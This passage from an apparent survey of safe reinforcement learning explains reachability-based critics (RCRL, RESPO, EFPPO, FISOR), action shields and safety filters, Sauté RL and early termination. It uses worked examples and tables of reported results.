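Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends immediately, and only the current value of g counts. The new recursion is a contraction: each pass multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so repeated passes converge to the same answer from any starting guess. At γ = 0.9, for example, the wrong value of 5 in cell 1 falls to 4.1 after one pass and eventually reaches −4.

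The table shows the results for the corridor. The last column is the discounted sum of costs under the safest policy, with a cost of 1 for every step in the pit.

| Cell | g | Exact V_g | Discounted V_g, γ = 0.9 | Discounted cost, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 (ice) | −2 | 1 | 0.52 | 8.1 |
| 4 (ice) | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 5 (pit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

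Discounting can lower a state's value but never raise it, so any error makes the state look safer than it is. At γ = 0.7, cell 3 has a value of −0.32 and wrongly appears safe. Longer slides need a higher γ. On a long icy slope with g = −1 in every cell, cells seven or more steps from the pit wrongly appear safe at γ = 0.9, as do cells 69 or more steps away at γ = 0.99.

Hsu and colleagues found that this bias disappears in the related reach-avoid problem, in which the agent must reach a target without a violation on the way. An episode that ends early counts as a failure unless the agent is already at the target, so discounting makes the result more cautious.

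Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than grid-based methods can handle.

### Why not use the sum of costs?

The discounted cost in the table separates the same cells as V_g does. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the expected sum of costs is zero exactly when the policy stays safe forever.

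The difference matters when a neural network has to estimate these values. A sum of costs cannot be negative, so every safe state sits exactly on the borderline, at zero, and an error of 0.1 is enough to make cell 2 look unsafe. Its reachability value is −3, so it would still look safe with an error of that size. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested both measures on a navigation task in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Even when they accepted states with an estimated cost of up to 0.001, the cost measure wrongly excluded a large part of the feasible set. In a further test, using the cost measure instead of the reachability value lowered the reward in all eight tasks.

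*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) builds on a third measure, γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.81 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 4 and zero in cells 1 and 2. The measure is higher the sooner a violation will happen, and the paper extends it to reflect severity as well. Safe states again have a value of exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a small positive threshold.

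### RCRL: one policy for reward and safety

A policy that only minimises V_g would step back to cell 1 and stay there, even if all the reward were in cell 2. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), Yu and colleagues' method, instead maximises reward subject to V_g(s) ≤ 0 in every feasible starting state. It measures V_g under the current policy, so the recursion uses the policy's action instead of the safest one. For starting states outside the feasible set, RCRL trains the policy to minimise the worst violation.

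Nobody knows at the start of training which states are feasible. RCRL therefore applies the constraint to all starting states and uses a multiplier network λ(s), as SSAC does. The policy minimises

E[ −Q(s, a) + λ(s) Q_g(s, a) ],

where Q_g(s, a) is the reachability value when the agent takes action a first. As in joint synthesis, λ(s) climbs to a cap wherever no policy can meet the constraint. The cap is so high that reward hardly matters in those states.

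Yu and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and the multiplier learns more slowly than the policy. If the starting states cover the whole feasible set, a policy that satisfies the constraint keeps every state in it safe. They tested the method on an object whose position and speed must both stay between −5 and 5, with a maximum acceleration of 0.5. At speed v the object needs v² units to stop, so at speed 2 it must be at least 4 units from the edge ahead. The learned set closely matched the numerical solution, while a controller with a barrier function protected a smaller set.

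In the drone task, Yu and colleagues used reachable actor-critic (RAC), a version of RCRL built on soft actor-critic. The trained drone followed the circle closely wherever the altitude limits allowed. However, RCRL is not safe during training, because it explores up to the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside, which leads to more violations early on.

The method can also enforce a cumulative limit in every episode, such as a limit on the battery energy an electric car uses. The designer adds the amount remaining before the limit to the state and sets g to the negative of that amount, so g becomes positive when the car exceeds the limit.

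### RESPO: the probability of a violation

Ganai and colleagues point out that the worst violation is a poor guide for an agent that is already violating a constraint. Suppose a robot is 1 metre inside a forbidden zone. Whether it leaves at once or stays half a metre inside for an hour, the worst violation is 1 metre. RCRL therefore cannot guarantee that the robot returns to the feasible set, even when it could.

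Reachability estimation for safe policy optimization (RESPO) minimises the discounted sum of costs in states outside the feasible set, which favours leaving them quickly. In a deterministic environment with discount factor γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy provably returns to the feasible set whenever any policy can.

RESPO also allows for chance. It estimates p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint at some point. Suppose that an agent in cell 2 of the corridor can no longer stay where it is, and that a step to the left has a 10% chance of ending on the ice instead of in cell 1. If cell 1 is completely safe, stepping left is the safest choice, and p is 0.1 in cell 2. The policy maximises

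E[ (1 − p(s)) (V(s) − λV_c(s)) − p(s) V_c(s) ],

where V_c is the expected discounted cost. When p is zero, this is a Lagrangian method with a budget of zero. When p is 1, the policy ignores reward and only reduces cost. The update of λ carries the same weight of 1 − p, so states in which a violation is certain no longer push the multiplier up. As in other Lagrangian methods with a budget of zero, it still cannot fall.

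The agent learns p with the recursion p(s) = max(violation now, γ p(s′)), where "violation now" is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. On the original corridor, this gives the same values as Hao and colleagues' starting point, γᴺ. If the learning rate for p is too high, p measures the danger of the current policy instead of the safest one, and if it is too low, λ may become very large in the meantime. Ganai and colleagues found that both mistakes made the policy overcautious.

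### EFPPO: an allowance instead of a multiplier

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove the multiplier altogether. They express the task as a penalty l(s), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and give the policy an allowance z for the total penalty. Their algorithm, EFPPO, trains the policy to minimise the larger of two numbers:

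max( worst future g, total penalty − z ).

The result is zero or less only if the policy is safe and stays within its allowance. The algorithm then searches for the smallest z for which a policy can meet both conditions.

Suppose a short route has a total penalty of 4 and a worst g of 1, and a longer route has a total penalty of 10 and a worst g of −2. With z = 5, the short route scores max(1, −1) = 1 and the long route scores max(−2, 5) = 5, so the policy takes the short route, which is unsafe. The short route's score stays at 1 however large z becomes. At z = 10, the long route scores max(−2, 0) = 0, so the policy takes the safe route. This is the smallest allowance at which either route scores zero or less.

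Since the penalties add up over time, the agent subtracts l(s) from z at each step:

V(s, z) = min over actions of max( g(s), V(s′, z − l(s)) ).

EFPPO first uses a modified version of PPO to train a policy for a range of allowances z. It then finds the smallest workable z for many sampled states by bisection, and trains a network to predict this value for other states.

A Lagrangian method with a budget of zero multiplies its safety gradients by a λ that only grows. EFPPO instead subtracts the allowance z inside the maximum, so z does not change the size of the gradients. The allowance also has the same units as the task penalty, so a reasonable upper limit is easier to estimate. So and Fan used EFPPO to stabilise a simulated F-16, which has 17 state variables, close to the ground. The safety rate was slightly lower with the predicted z than with a larger fixed one, which they attribute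 to small errors in the prediction.

### FISOR: learning from recorded data

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot test which actions are safe. The recursion takes a minimum over all actions, and a network may wrongly assign a very low danger to an unrecorded action. Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), estimates the minimum from recorded actions only. It fits V_g to the recorded values of Q_g with an asymmetric squared error that weights values below the estimate by 0.9 and values above it by 0.1.

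Suppose the data for one state contain two equally common actions, with Q_g values of −2 and 4. Their average is 1, which would make the state look infeasible. The asymmetric error gives −1.4, which shows that a safe action exists.

FISOR then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving some more weight than others. In feasible states, it ignores actions with a positive Q_g and gives more weight to those with a high reward advantage. In infeasible states, it gives more weight to actions that reduce the worst violation. When Zheng and colleagues removed the rule for infeasible states, violations rose sharply because the agent no longer learned to recover.

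RCRL has to learn its values, multiplier and policy together, so errors in one can spread to the others. FISOR learns the feasible set and the reward advantages without using the new policy, and needs no multiplier. Its main weakness is its reliance on the dataset. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a small dataset can hurt performance, and suggest further learning in the real environment to remedy this.

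### Safe Score Matching: keeping several safe routes open

The safe actions in a state may form separate groups. Suppose a drone faces an obstacle and must steer at least 20 degrees to the left or right. A Gaussian policy centred on 30 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, will turn too little about 16% of the time. A narrower distribution would be safer but would explore less, and could settle on the first route it found even if the other were faster.

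Removing the randomness does not solve the problem. If a policy steers left from one starting point and right from another, and its output changes continuously between them, it must steer straight at the obstacle from some point in between.

A diffusion policy, such as the one in ALGD, can cover both groups. When Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion policy with a Gaussian one, FISOR exceeded the cost limit in five of six tasks, while the original version stayed within it in all six.

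*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) applies this approach to an agent that learns by interacting with its environment. It replaces ALGD's Lagrangian with two rules. The policy learns to move safe actions in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest when the state is feasible, and to move the action in the direction that lowers Q_g fastest when it is infeasible. In one test, a simulated drone starting from almost the same position each time sometimes passed the obstacles on the left and sometimes on the right.

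To decide which rule applies, the algorithm needs the lowest Q_g among all actions. It estimates this from one action sampled from the policy and several random variations of it. The search may miss the safest action, but it cannot return a value below the critic's true minimum, so an error at this step can only make the decision more cautious. Li and colleagues also tried separate samples from the policy instead of variations, but the drone became less accurate because the samples clustered around the preferred routes and missed safer actions between them.

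### The largest set an energy function can protect

No valid energy function can keep the system safe if it starts outside the feasible set. If φ keeps the system safe starting from a given state, then some policy avoids violations from that state, so V_g is zero or less there by definition.

The exact V_g is a valid energy function. By the undiscounted recursion, every state s has some action that leads to a next state s′ with V_g(s′) ≤ V_g(s). A filter based on the exact V_g would allow every action that leads to another feasible state, so the braking robot could wait until the last safe moment to brake.

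The disadvantage is that the agent has to learn V_g. A designer can derive a safety index from the robot's top speed and braking power before training starts, but the agent in the corridor must reach the pit, or have data from an agent that did, to learn that cell 3 is unsafe. Like an ordinary cost critic, a reachability critic also relies on its own estimates for later states, whereas SSAC's critic estimates only one step ahead.

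### Chance, caution and learned critics

Most of these methods assume that an action has only one possible outcome. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with V_g = −3 or one with V_g = 1. A critic trained on the average would learn a value of −1 and treat the action as safe, even though half of the attempts end in a violation.

One answer is to estimate the probability of a violation, as RESPO does. Akametalu and colleagues instead assume that the disturbance is always the most harmful one within fixed limits. The recursion then takes the maximum over disturbances as well as the minimum over actions. This protects against every disturbance within the limits, but it can be extremely cautious. If a gust of wind can push the agent one cell to the right after each move, cells 1 and 2 remain feasible as long as the agent keeps stepping left. If the gust can push it two cells,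 even an agent in cell 1 can end up on the ice, so no cell is feasible, even if such a gust occurs only once in a million steps.

RCRL lets the agent take any action that keeps V_g at zero or below, not only the safest one, so the agent can still pursue reward inside the feasible set.

Learning an accurate critic is harder. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge for RCRL. The contraction guarantees that exact updates converge, but not that a neural network will learn the right values from data that change as the policy changes. Li and colleagues show that a known bound on the critic's error could serve as a safety margin, but acknowledge that such a bound is hard to establish.

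Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the learned policy as untrusted. A separate supervisor uses a model to predict what will happen and overrides the policy when necessary. This can restore the guarantee of zero violations, but it again requires a reliable model.

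## Checking and correcting actions outside the policy

A supervisor that overrides a policy can be much simpler than the policy. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested this on an agent that learned the Atari submarine game Seaquest from screen images. They treated the agent's neural network as a black box and enforced two rules on its actions. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface if it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shielded agent never broke either rule, and its scores were no worse.

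Like filters built on energy functions, these methods aim to make safety independent of what the policy has learned. A separate filter also works with any learning algorithm, but the designer must supply or learn some model of which actions are unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues consider such a model unavoidable whenever the set of allowed actions depends on the state.

### Shields built from rules

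A shield is a filter built automatically from a rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", so it can express requirements about sequences of events as well as single states.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch. The agent must learn to save heating energy, but the shield's model contains only the flow limits.

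The computer calculates the allowed actions for the worst possible flows. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state in which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second. The computer marks this state because the level could reach 100. It then marks 96 litres with two seconds to go, and therefore forbids opening the valve at 94 litres. The table shows the result, in whole litres, once the valve is free to move.

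| Valve position | May stay as it is | May switch |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | May stay closed at 2 litres or more | May open at 93 litres or less |
| Open | May stay open at 97 litres or less | May close at 4 litres or more |

The shield keeps an open valve open below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before a closed valve may open again. It uses the same backward calculation as the five-cell corridor, but with yes-or-no answers instead of values. The shield blocks an action only if, under the model, that action could make a violation unavoidable. It can either give the policy a list of allowed actions in advance or check the policy's choice and replace it if necessary.

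In two grid worlds, a driving task, the water tank and Seaquest, shielded agents broke no rules, and in most cases they also learned faster. Without a shield, the simulated car was still crashing at the end of training. The tank's shield took less than a second to compute, but Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the method suits only small, discrete sets of states. The safety guarantee also fails if the real environment does something the model rules out.

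A shield that guards against every possible outcome may leave no action available in a very unpredictable environment. Probabilistic shields, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed in 2020, calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation and compare that risk with the safest action's. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and the shield tolerates twice the minimum, it allows an action with a 1.5% risk and blocks one with 3%. Some action always remains available, but violations can still happen. Krasowski and colleagues cite experiments in which both kinds of shield improved performance and reduced the experience agents needed.

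### A safety layer learned from data

For continuous actions, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replace the hand-written model with one learned from recorded data. A small neural network takes the state and outputs a vector w(s), which describes how each part of the action changes the constraint function over one step:

g(s′) ≈ g(s) + w(s)·a.

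The safety layer then corrects the wanted action a_w with the same closed formula as a control barrier function, but applied to the predicted g:

a = a_w − max(0, g(s) + w(s)·a_w) w(s) / ‖w(s)‖².

Suppose g(s) = −0.05, w(s) = (0.1, 0) and the policy outputs the velocity (2, 1). The predicted g is 0.15, so the layer changes the velocity to (0.5, 1). The robot approaches the wall more slowly but moves alongside it at the same speed. The formula assumes that only one constraint, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, requires a correction at a time.

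Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, with ten training runs each. No run violated a constraint, though this excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions that supplied the data for each task, some of which ended when the agent crossed a limit. Agents trained instead with a reward penalty for getting too close to the walls committed many violations at all six penalty distances tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

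The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can react too late if the agent has built up speed. Dalal and colleagues compensated by adding a margin, which they set to 5% of the corridor's width in the spaceship task. That was enough for these tasks, but a faster or heavier vehicle would need a larger margin. They also found that a more accurate model did not always correct actions better. Training on data in which each episode repeated one random action gave lower prediction errors but worse corrections than training on data with a new random action at each step.

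### Handing control to another policy

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a task policy to maximize reward and a recovery policy solely to reduce risk. A risk critic estimates the discounted probability that an action proposed by the task policy will lead to a constraint violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action for that step instead. The critic first learns from recorded data that include violations, then keeps learning while the task policy trains.

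With this division, the task policy does not have to balance reward against safety, but the protection depends on how accurate the critic is. Krasowski and colleagues place Recovery RL among methods with probabilistic safety, which occasionally fail to detect an unsafe action.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies a similar switch to a cost budget d. The agent already has a cautious policy, the prior, and may take its own action only if

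cost so far + estimated future cost < d.

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and follows the prior afterwards. It is deliberately pessimistic where the learned model is uncertain. If the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 15, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 8, but not one with 11. The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent meets its safety constraint in every training episode if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. A filter outside the policy can therefore enforce a CMDP's budget on total cost as well as a limit at each step.

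### ATACOM: actions that cannot break the constraint

ATACOM, which Puze Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes what the policy's output means, so that no output can command an unsafe movement. The name stands for acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold. The method adds a variable μ and turns the constraint g(s) ≤ 0 into an equation:

g(s) + ½μ² = 0.

Since μ² cannot be negative, g(s) stays at or below zero as long as the equation holds. The policy chooses only directions of movement that keep the equation true.

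For example, suppose a robot controls its own velocity and must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, so g = 1 − d, where d is its distance from the wall. If it approaches at speed v, then g rises at rate v, and μ must change so that v + μ(dμ/dt) = 0. This holds if v = μα and dμ/dt = −α, where α is the policy's output. At 3 metres, μ is 2 and the approach speed is 2α. At 1.02 metres, μ is 0.2 and the approach speed is 0.2α. At 1 metre, the approach speed is zero whatever the policy outputs, although a robot on a floor could still move along the wall.

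The designer must know g and how it changes with the robot's position, and the robot must follow velocity commands accurately. Because the robot moves in finite steps, ATACOM also adds a correction that cancels small departures from the equation.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters with hard guarantees into three groups by how they change the action. In the braking example, the robot 2.1 metres from the obstacle had to brake at between 3.64 and 4 metres per second squared. Suppose the policy proposes not to brake at all:

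- Projection picks the closest safe action, 3.64.
- Replacement ignores the proposal and uses a failsafe action, such as 4, or a random one from the safe range.
- Masking prevents the proposal, because the policy can choose only from the safe range.

Masking is simple when there are few actions. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, masking removes it and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the policy's whole range to fit the safe range. Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre, so it could not handle the braking robot, whose safe actions all lie at one end.

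Their benchmark simulated two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone at a fixed point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. Every filter used the same precomputed safe set. The researchers trained five versions of standard learning algorithms, running each configuration ten times. The table shows drone results after training with continuous PPO and with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Rewards closer to zero are better.

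| Method | PPO reward | PPO steps corrected | TD3 reward | TD3 steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.86 | – | −0.90 | – |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Replacement, failsafe action | −0.27 | 27% | −0.26 | 5% |
| Projection | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Masking | −0.43 | – | −0.16 | – |

All the filters prevented every violation, while the two unfiltered policies had violation rates of 94% and 95%. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is also easy to build. However, results varied widely by algorithm, and masking was the best method with TD3 but the worst filter with PPO.

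In practice, projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions are available for the next step, and small rounding errors can make its optimisation problem unsolvable. Both tasks were small and the safety model was correct by design, so the benchmark compares how well agents learn with a safety filter but doesn't test how well the filters handle errors.

### Which action gets the credit?

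The main objection to filters is that they complicate learning. If the policy proposes one action and the robot takes another, the algorithm has to attribute the reward to one or the other.

When Krasowski and colleagues compared the options using PPO and random replacement on the drone task, crediting the proposed action gave the reward of −0.39 in the table. Crediting the executed action lowered it to −0.43, and the filter corrected 86% of steps. PPO is designed to learn from its current policy's actions, but the replacements came from the filter. Crediting the proposed action but subtracting a penalty for each correction worked best, with a reward of −0.28 and corrections in 10% of steps. For soft actor-critic, which can learn from other policies' actions, the choice made almost no difference.

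Crediting the proposed action also has a weakness, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action. In the braking example, projection turns both 0 and 3 into 3.64, so the critic cannot learn that 3 was nearly right. A penalty proportional to the correction distinguishes the two proposals, as does the imaginary cost in S-3PO.

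Penalties can also keep the agent from learning the best behavior. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, every agent that received a penalty settled on a longer path than necessary. The only agent to find the best path received no penalty and ranked three actions at each step. The shield chose the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent could learn about several actions at once.

Cao and colleagues instead blend the policy's action with a safe one:

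a = (1 − m) a_policy + m a_safe.

The weight m rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. If the safe action is to brake at 4 and m is 0.95, proposals of 0 and 3 become 3.8 and 3.95. Both are safe, and the critic can still distinguish them. The blend also shrinks the policy's random exploration near danger, to 5% of its usual spread in this example. The formula for m limits the probability of an unsafe action but doesn't rule one out, so the method also keeps a hard override. Cao and colleagues report that the method is as safe as standard filters and earns rewards that match or exceed those of competing methods.

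### Dependence on the filter

A policy may never unlearn mistakes that a shield always corrects, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training, regardless of which action is credited with the reward.

Adding a filter only after training can make the robot oscillate, because the policy was trained without the filter's corrections and may repeatedly push against a constraint while the filter pushes back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this problem with a small drone that had to follow a path. Their filter predicts several steps ahead and accepts an action only if it can still find a route to a region known to be safe. When they added the filter to a trained policy, the drone followed the path poorly.

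Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then made three changes to training. The filter corrected the policy's actions from the start, the reward included a penalty for the squared size of each correction, and every episode began in a state from which the filter could guarantee safety. Together these changes removed violations during training, sped up learning, improved the final performance and reduced the oscillation. In principle, the penalty should teach the policy to act safely without corrections, but they stress that nothing guarantees this. All their conclusions concern the policy and filter working together.

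*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also reports that a drifting car learned faster and earned higher rewards with a filter. The filter made large corrections early in training and few by the end. Even with the filter, the car strayed far enough from its path to end some early episodes.

A filter need not reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could take the system out of the feasible set. Such a filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so the agent can still learn that policy. Every other policy becomes safe once filtered, so none can earn more. The agent needs no penalty and no knowledge of the filter, but the filter must stay on after training. In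 tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, filtered agents had no violations during training and finished with rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered agents.

The proof does not cover a filter that is too cautious. The safety index in the braking example makes the robot brake at 2.1 metres when 1.5 would be enough, and training cannot recover the reward available between those distances. A perfect filter requires the exact feasible set, which is hard to compute for complicated machines.

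*FAITH* (2026) learns the filter for such machines and, like Oh and colleagues, leaves safety out of the task reward. It uses a safety critic and a backup policy to train the filter on stored experience, while the task policy learns to earn reward with its actions passing through the filter. The stored data keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe steps so that the filter can still detect danger as the task policy becomes safer. *FAITH* then deploys the task policy and the filter together, so the policy depends on the filter by design.

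## Changing the task so that ordinary learning avoids danger

A designer can change the rewards, the information in the state or the rule for ending an episode so that the policy with the highest reward is also a safe one. A standard algorithm can then learn that policy without a constrained solver, so there is no Lagrange multiplier to keep adjusting and no safety filter to run alongside the policy. These changes usually require only a cost signal, not a model of the environment.

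### Fixed penalties

The simplest change is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, which amounts to a Lagrangian method with a constant λ. The right λ is hard to guess, and for some tasks no λ works. Moghimi and Ávila Pires give an example with two actions. Leaving ends the episode with no reward, while staying earns a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The agent must earn as much as possible while keeping its average total reward at 1 or less, so each unit of reward is also a unit of cost.

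With a discount factor of 0.9, the best CMDP policy randomly stays about 53% of the time. No fixed penalty makes the agent learn this policy. The agent stays forever if the penalty is below 1 and leaves at once if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy scores zero. An agent that remembers its total cost so far can do better than the random policy by staying once and then leaving, which makes the total exactly 1 in every episode.

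A large enough penalty makes the best safe policy optimal if every action has a deterministic outcome and the penalty applies to breaking the limit rather than to each unit of cost. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves this for tasks of fixed length that end at the first violation. For example, if the best safe policy earns a reward of 40 and no policy can earn more than 100 before it breaks the limit, any penalty above 60 makes the safe policy the best choice.

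The penalty for a crash must be larger when a dangerous action only sometimes causes one. If a shortcut is worth 10 extra points and carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a crash, only a penalty above 10,000 will deter the agent. If the agent can make the risk arbitrarily small, for example by driving slightly slower, some risk may be worth taking at any finite penalty.

Large penalties also slow learning. A critic that predicts values in the thousands can easily make an error of 100, which hides a reward difference of 10. Early in training, when the agent still breaks the limit often, doing nothing may score best.

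### Sauté RL: adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent the memory that the two-action task calls for. They add the remaining budget to the state and penalise the agent once it has overspent. If γ_c is the discount factor for costs, the budget left after step t is

wₜ = d − (c₀ + γ_c c₁ + … + γ_cᵗ cₜ).

Updating w requires the factor γ_cᵗ, which depends on the time. The method therefore tracks a rescaled budget, zₜ = wₜ₋₁ / γ_cᵗ, which follows a simpler rule:

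zₜ₊₁ = (wₜ₋₁ − γ_cᵗ cₜ) / γ_cᵗ⁺¹ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c, with z₀ = d.

The next value of z depends only on its current value and the current cost, so the enlarged task is still an MDP. The agent receives the usual reward while z is zero or more, and −n at every step while z is negative. The table shows an episode with a budget of 3, unit costs and no discounting.

| Step | Budget before the step | Cost | Budget after the step | Reward |
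|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Usual |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Usual |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Usual |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Usual |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Usual |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −n |

The agent may use up the whole budget, but the fourth unsafe step exceeds it. Since costs are never negative, the budget cannot recover, and every later step in the episode also gives the agent a reward of −n.

This turns a limit on the average into a limit on every episode, because each episode starts with its own budget and can't use what is left over from another. If n were infinite, a policy with any chance of exceeding the budget would have an infinitely bad expected score, so the best policy would stay within budget with probability 1. With a finite n, this holds only approximately.

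Wachi and colleagues classify Sauté RL as a method for the almost-sure cumulative constraint, which still allows unsafe steps unless the budget is zero.

The policy also needs the remaining budget as an input. Suppose two routes with costs of 1 and 3 meet at a crossing, and a shortcut beyond it has a cost of 2. With a budget of 3, the agent may take the shortcut only if it arrived by the lower-cost route. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from an agent balancing a double pendulum, the agent left much of the budget unspent and did the task considerably worse. In a simpler pendulum task, hiding the budget mattered little, because all episodes started in nearly the same position and used up the budget at a similar rate.

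### Sauté RL against Lagrangian methods

Sauté RL changes the environment rather than the algorithm, so Sootla and colleagues could apply it to PPO, TRPO, soft actor-critic and two model-based algorithms. They trained each agent five times and tested the resulting policies on 100 episodes. In the simpler pendulum task, with a safety budget of 30, the Sauté versions of all three model-free algorithms stayed within budget in every test episode. CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms exceeded the budget in some episodes.

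On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely. From some starting positions they pursued the task and ignored safety, and from others they stayed safe and neglected the task. Sauté TRPO had the best overall results. In a Safety Gym navigation task with a budget of 20, Sauté TRPO broke the limit in a few episodes, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian broke it regularly. A few other Sauté TRPO episodes earned so little reward that its average fell below TRPO-Lagrangian's.

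Changing n made only small differences on the double pendulum. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but such episodes became more common again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary task signal lay between 0 and 1.

Because the budget is part of the state, a designer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few episodes that broke the limit. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved safety. The idea also applies to text generation, where the budget can shrink as a language model writes.

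### Simmer: changing the budget during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues noticed that agents with small budgets had smaller bursts of cost early in training. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to the real one.

One version follows a planned schedule and corrects it with a controller like the one in PID Lagrangian methods, but without the derivative term. If the scheduled budget is 15, the controller lowers the next budget when the measured cost is 22 and raises it when the cost is 8. Another version uses a small second learner that chooses whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. Its reward is highest for lowering the budget when costs are too high and for raising it when costs are well below the limit.

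In the simpler pendulum task, both versions exceeded the budget in far fewer training episodes than Sauté PPO alone. Sootla and colleagues also added Simmer to a PID Lagrangian agent in six Safety Gym tasks, with five training runs each, and raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. This agent earned similar rewards to the PID Lagrangian agent alone, with generally lower costs and cost rates. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of final values. Simmer needs more experience because it effectively learns a series of policies for different budgets.

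### Ending the episode at a violation

Another way to rewrite the task is to end the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. The agent loses all later reward and receives a final reward, which the designer sets low enough to make violations unattractive. The final reward matters most when ordinary steps have negative rewards. If each step gives a reward of −0.1 and 200 steps remain, the agent could avoid a total reward of −20 by exceeding the budget immediately, so the final reward must be below −20.

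Early termination can speed up learning because the agent spends no time exploring what happens after a violation. Sun and colleagues show that early termination can reduce the worst-case loss during learning in proportion to the number of states it removes, for deterministic tasks in which unsafe states are inescapable. If 40 of 100 states are unsafe, the loss without early termination is at least 1.6 times as large as the loss with it.

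The drawback is that the agent sees only a small part of the environment. If most early episodes end near the start, it learns little about states farther away. Sun and colleagues address this with a recurrent network that summarises recent steps, which they expect to help the policy cope with unfamiliar states. They tested the method in a maze with lava. The table shows the number of successes out of ten.

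| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with a recurrent network | 10 | 8 |
| TD3, the algorithm it extends | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |

The methods compared differ in several ways. TD3 reuses stored experience and PPO does not, so early termination may account for only part of the advantage over PPO-Lagrangian.

Sun and colleagues also tried three tasks with positive budgets, including two from Safety Gym, but ended each training episode at the first unit of cost. Their agent finished with higher rewards and lower costs than the other methods. In the car task, this stricter rule did better than a version that tracked the remaining budget. The stricter rule would fail in a task that cannot be completed without some cost.

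### Constraints as terminations

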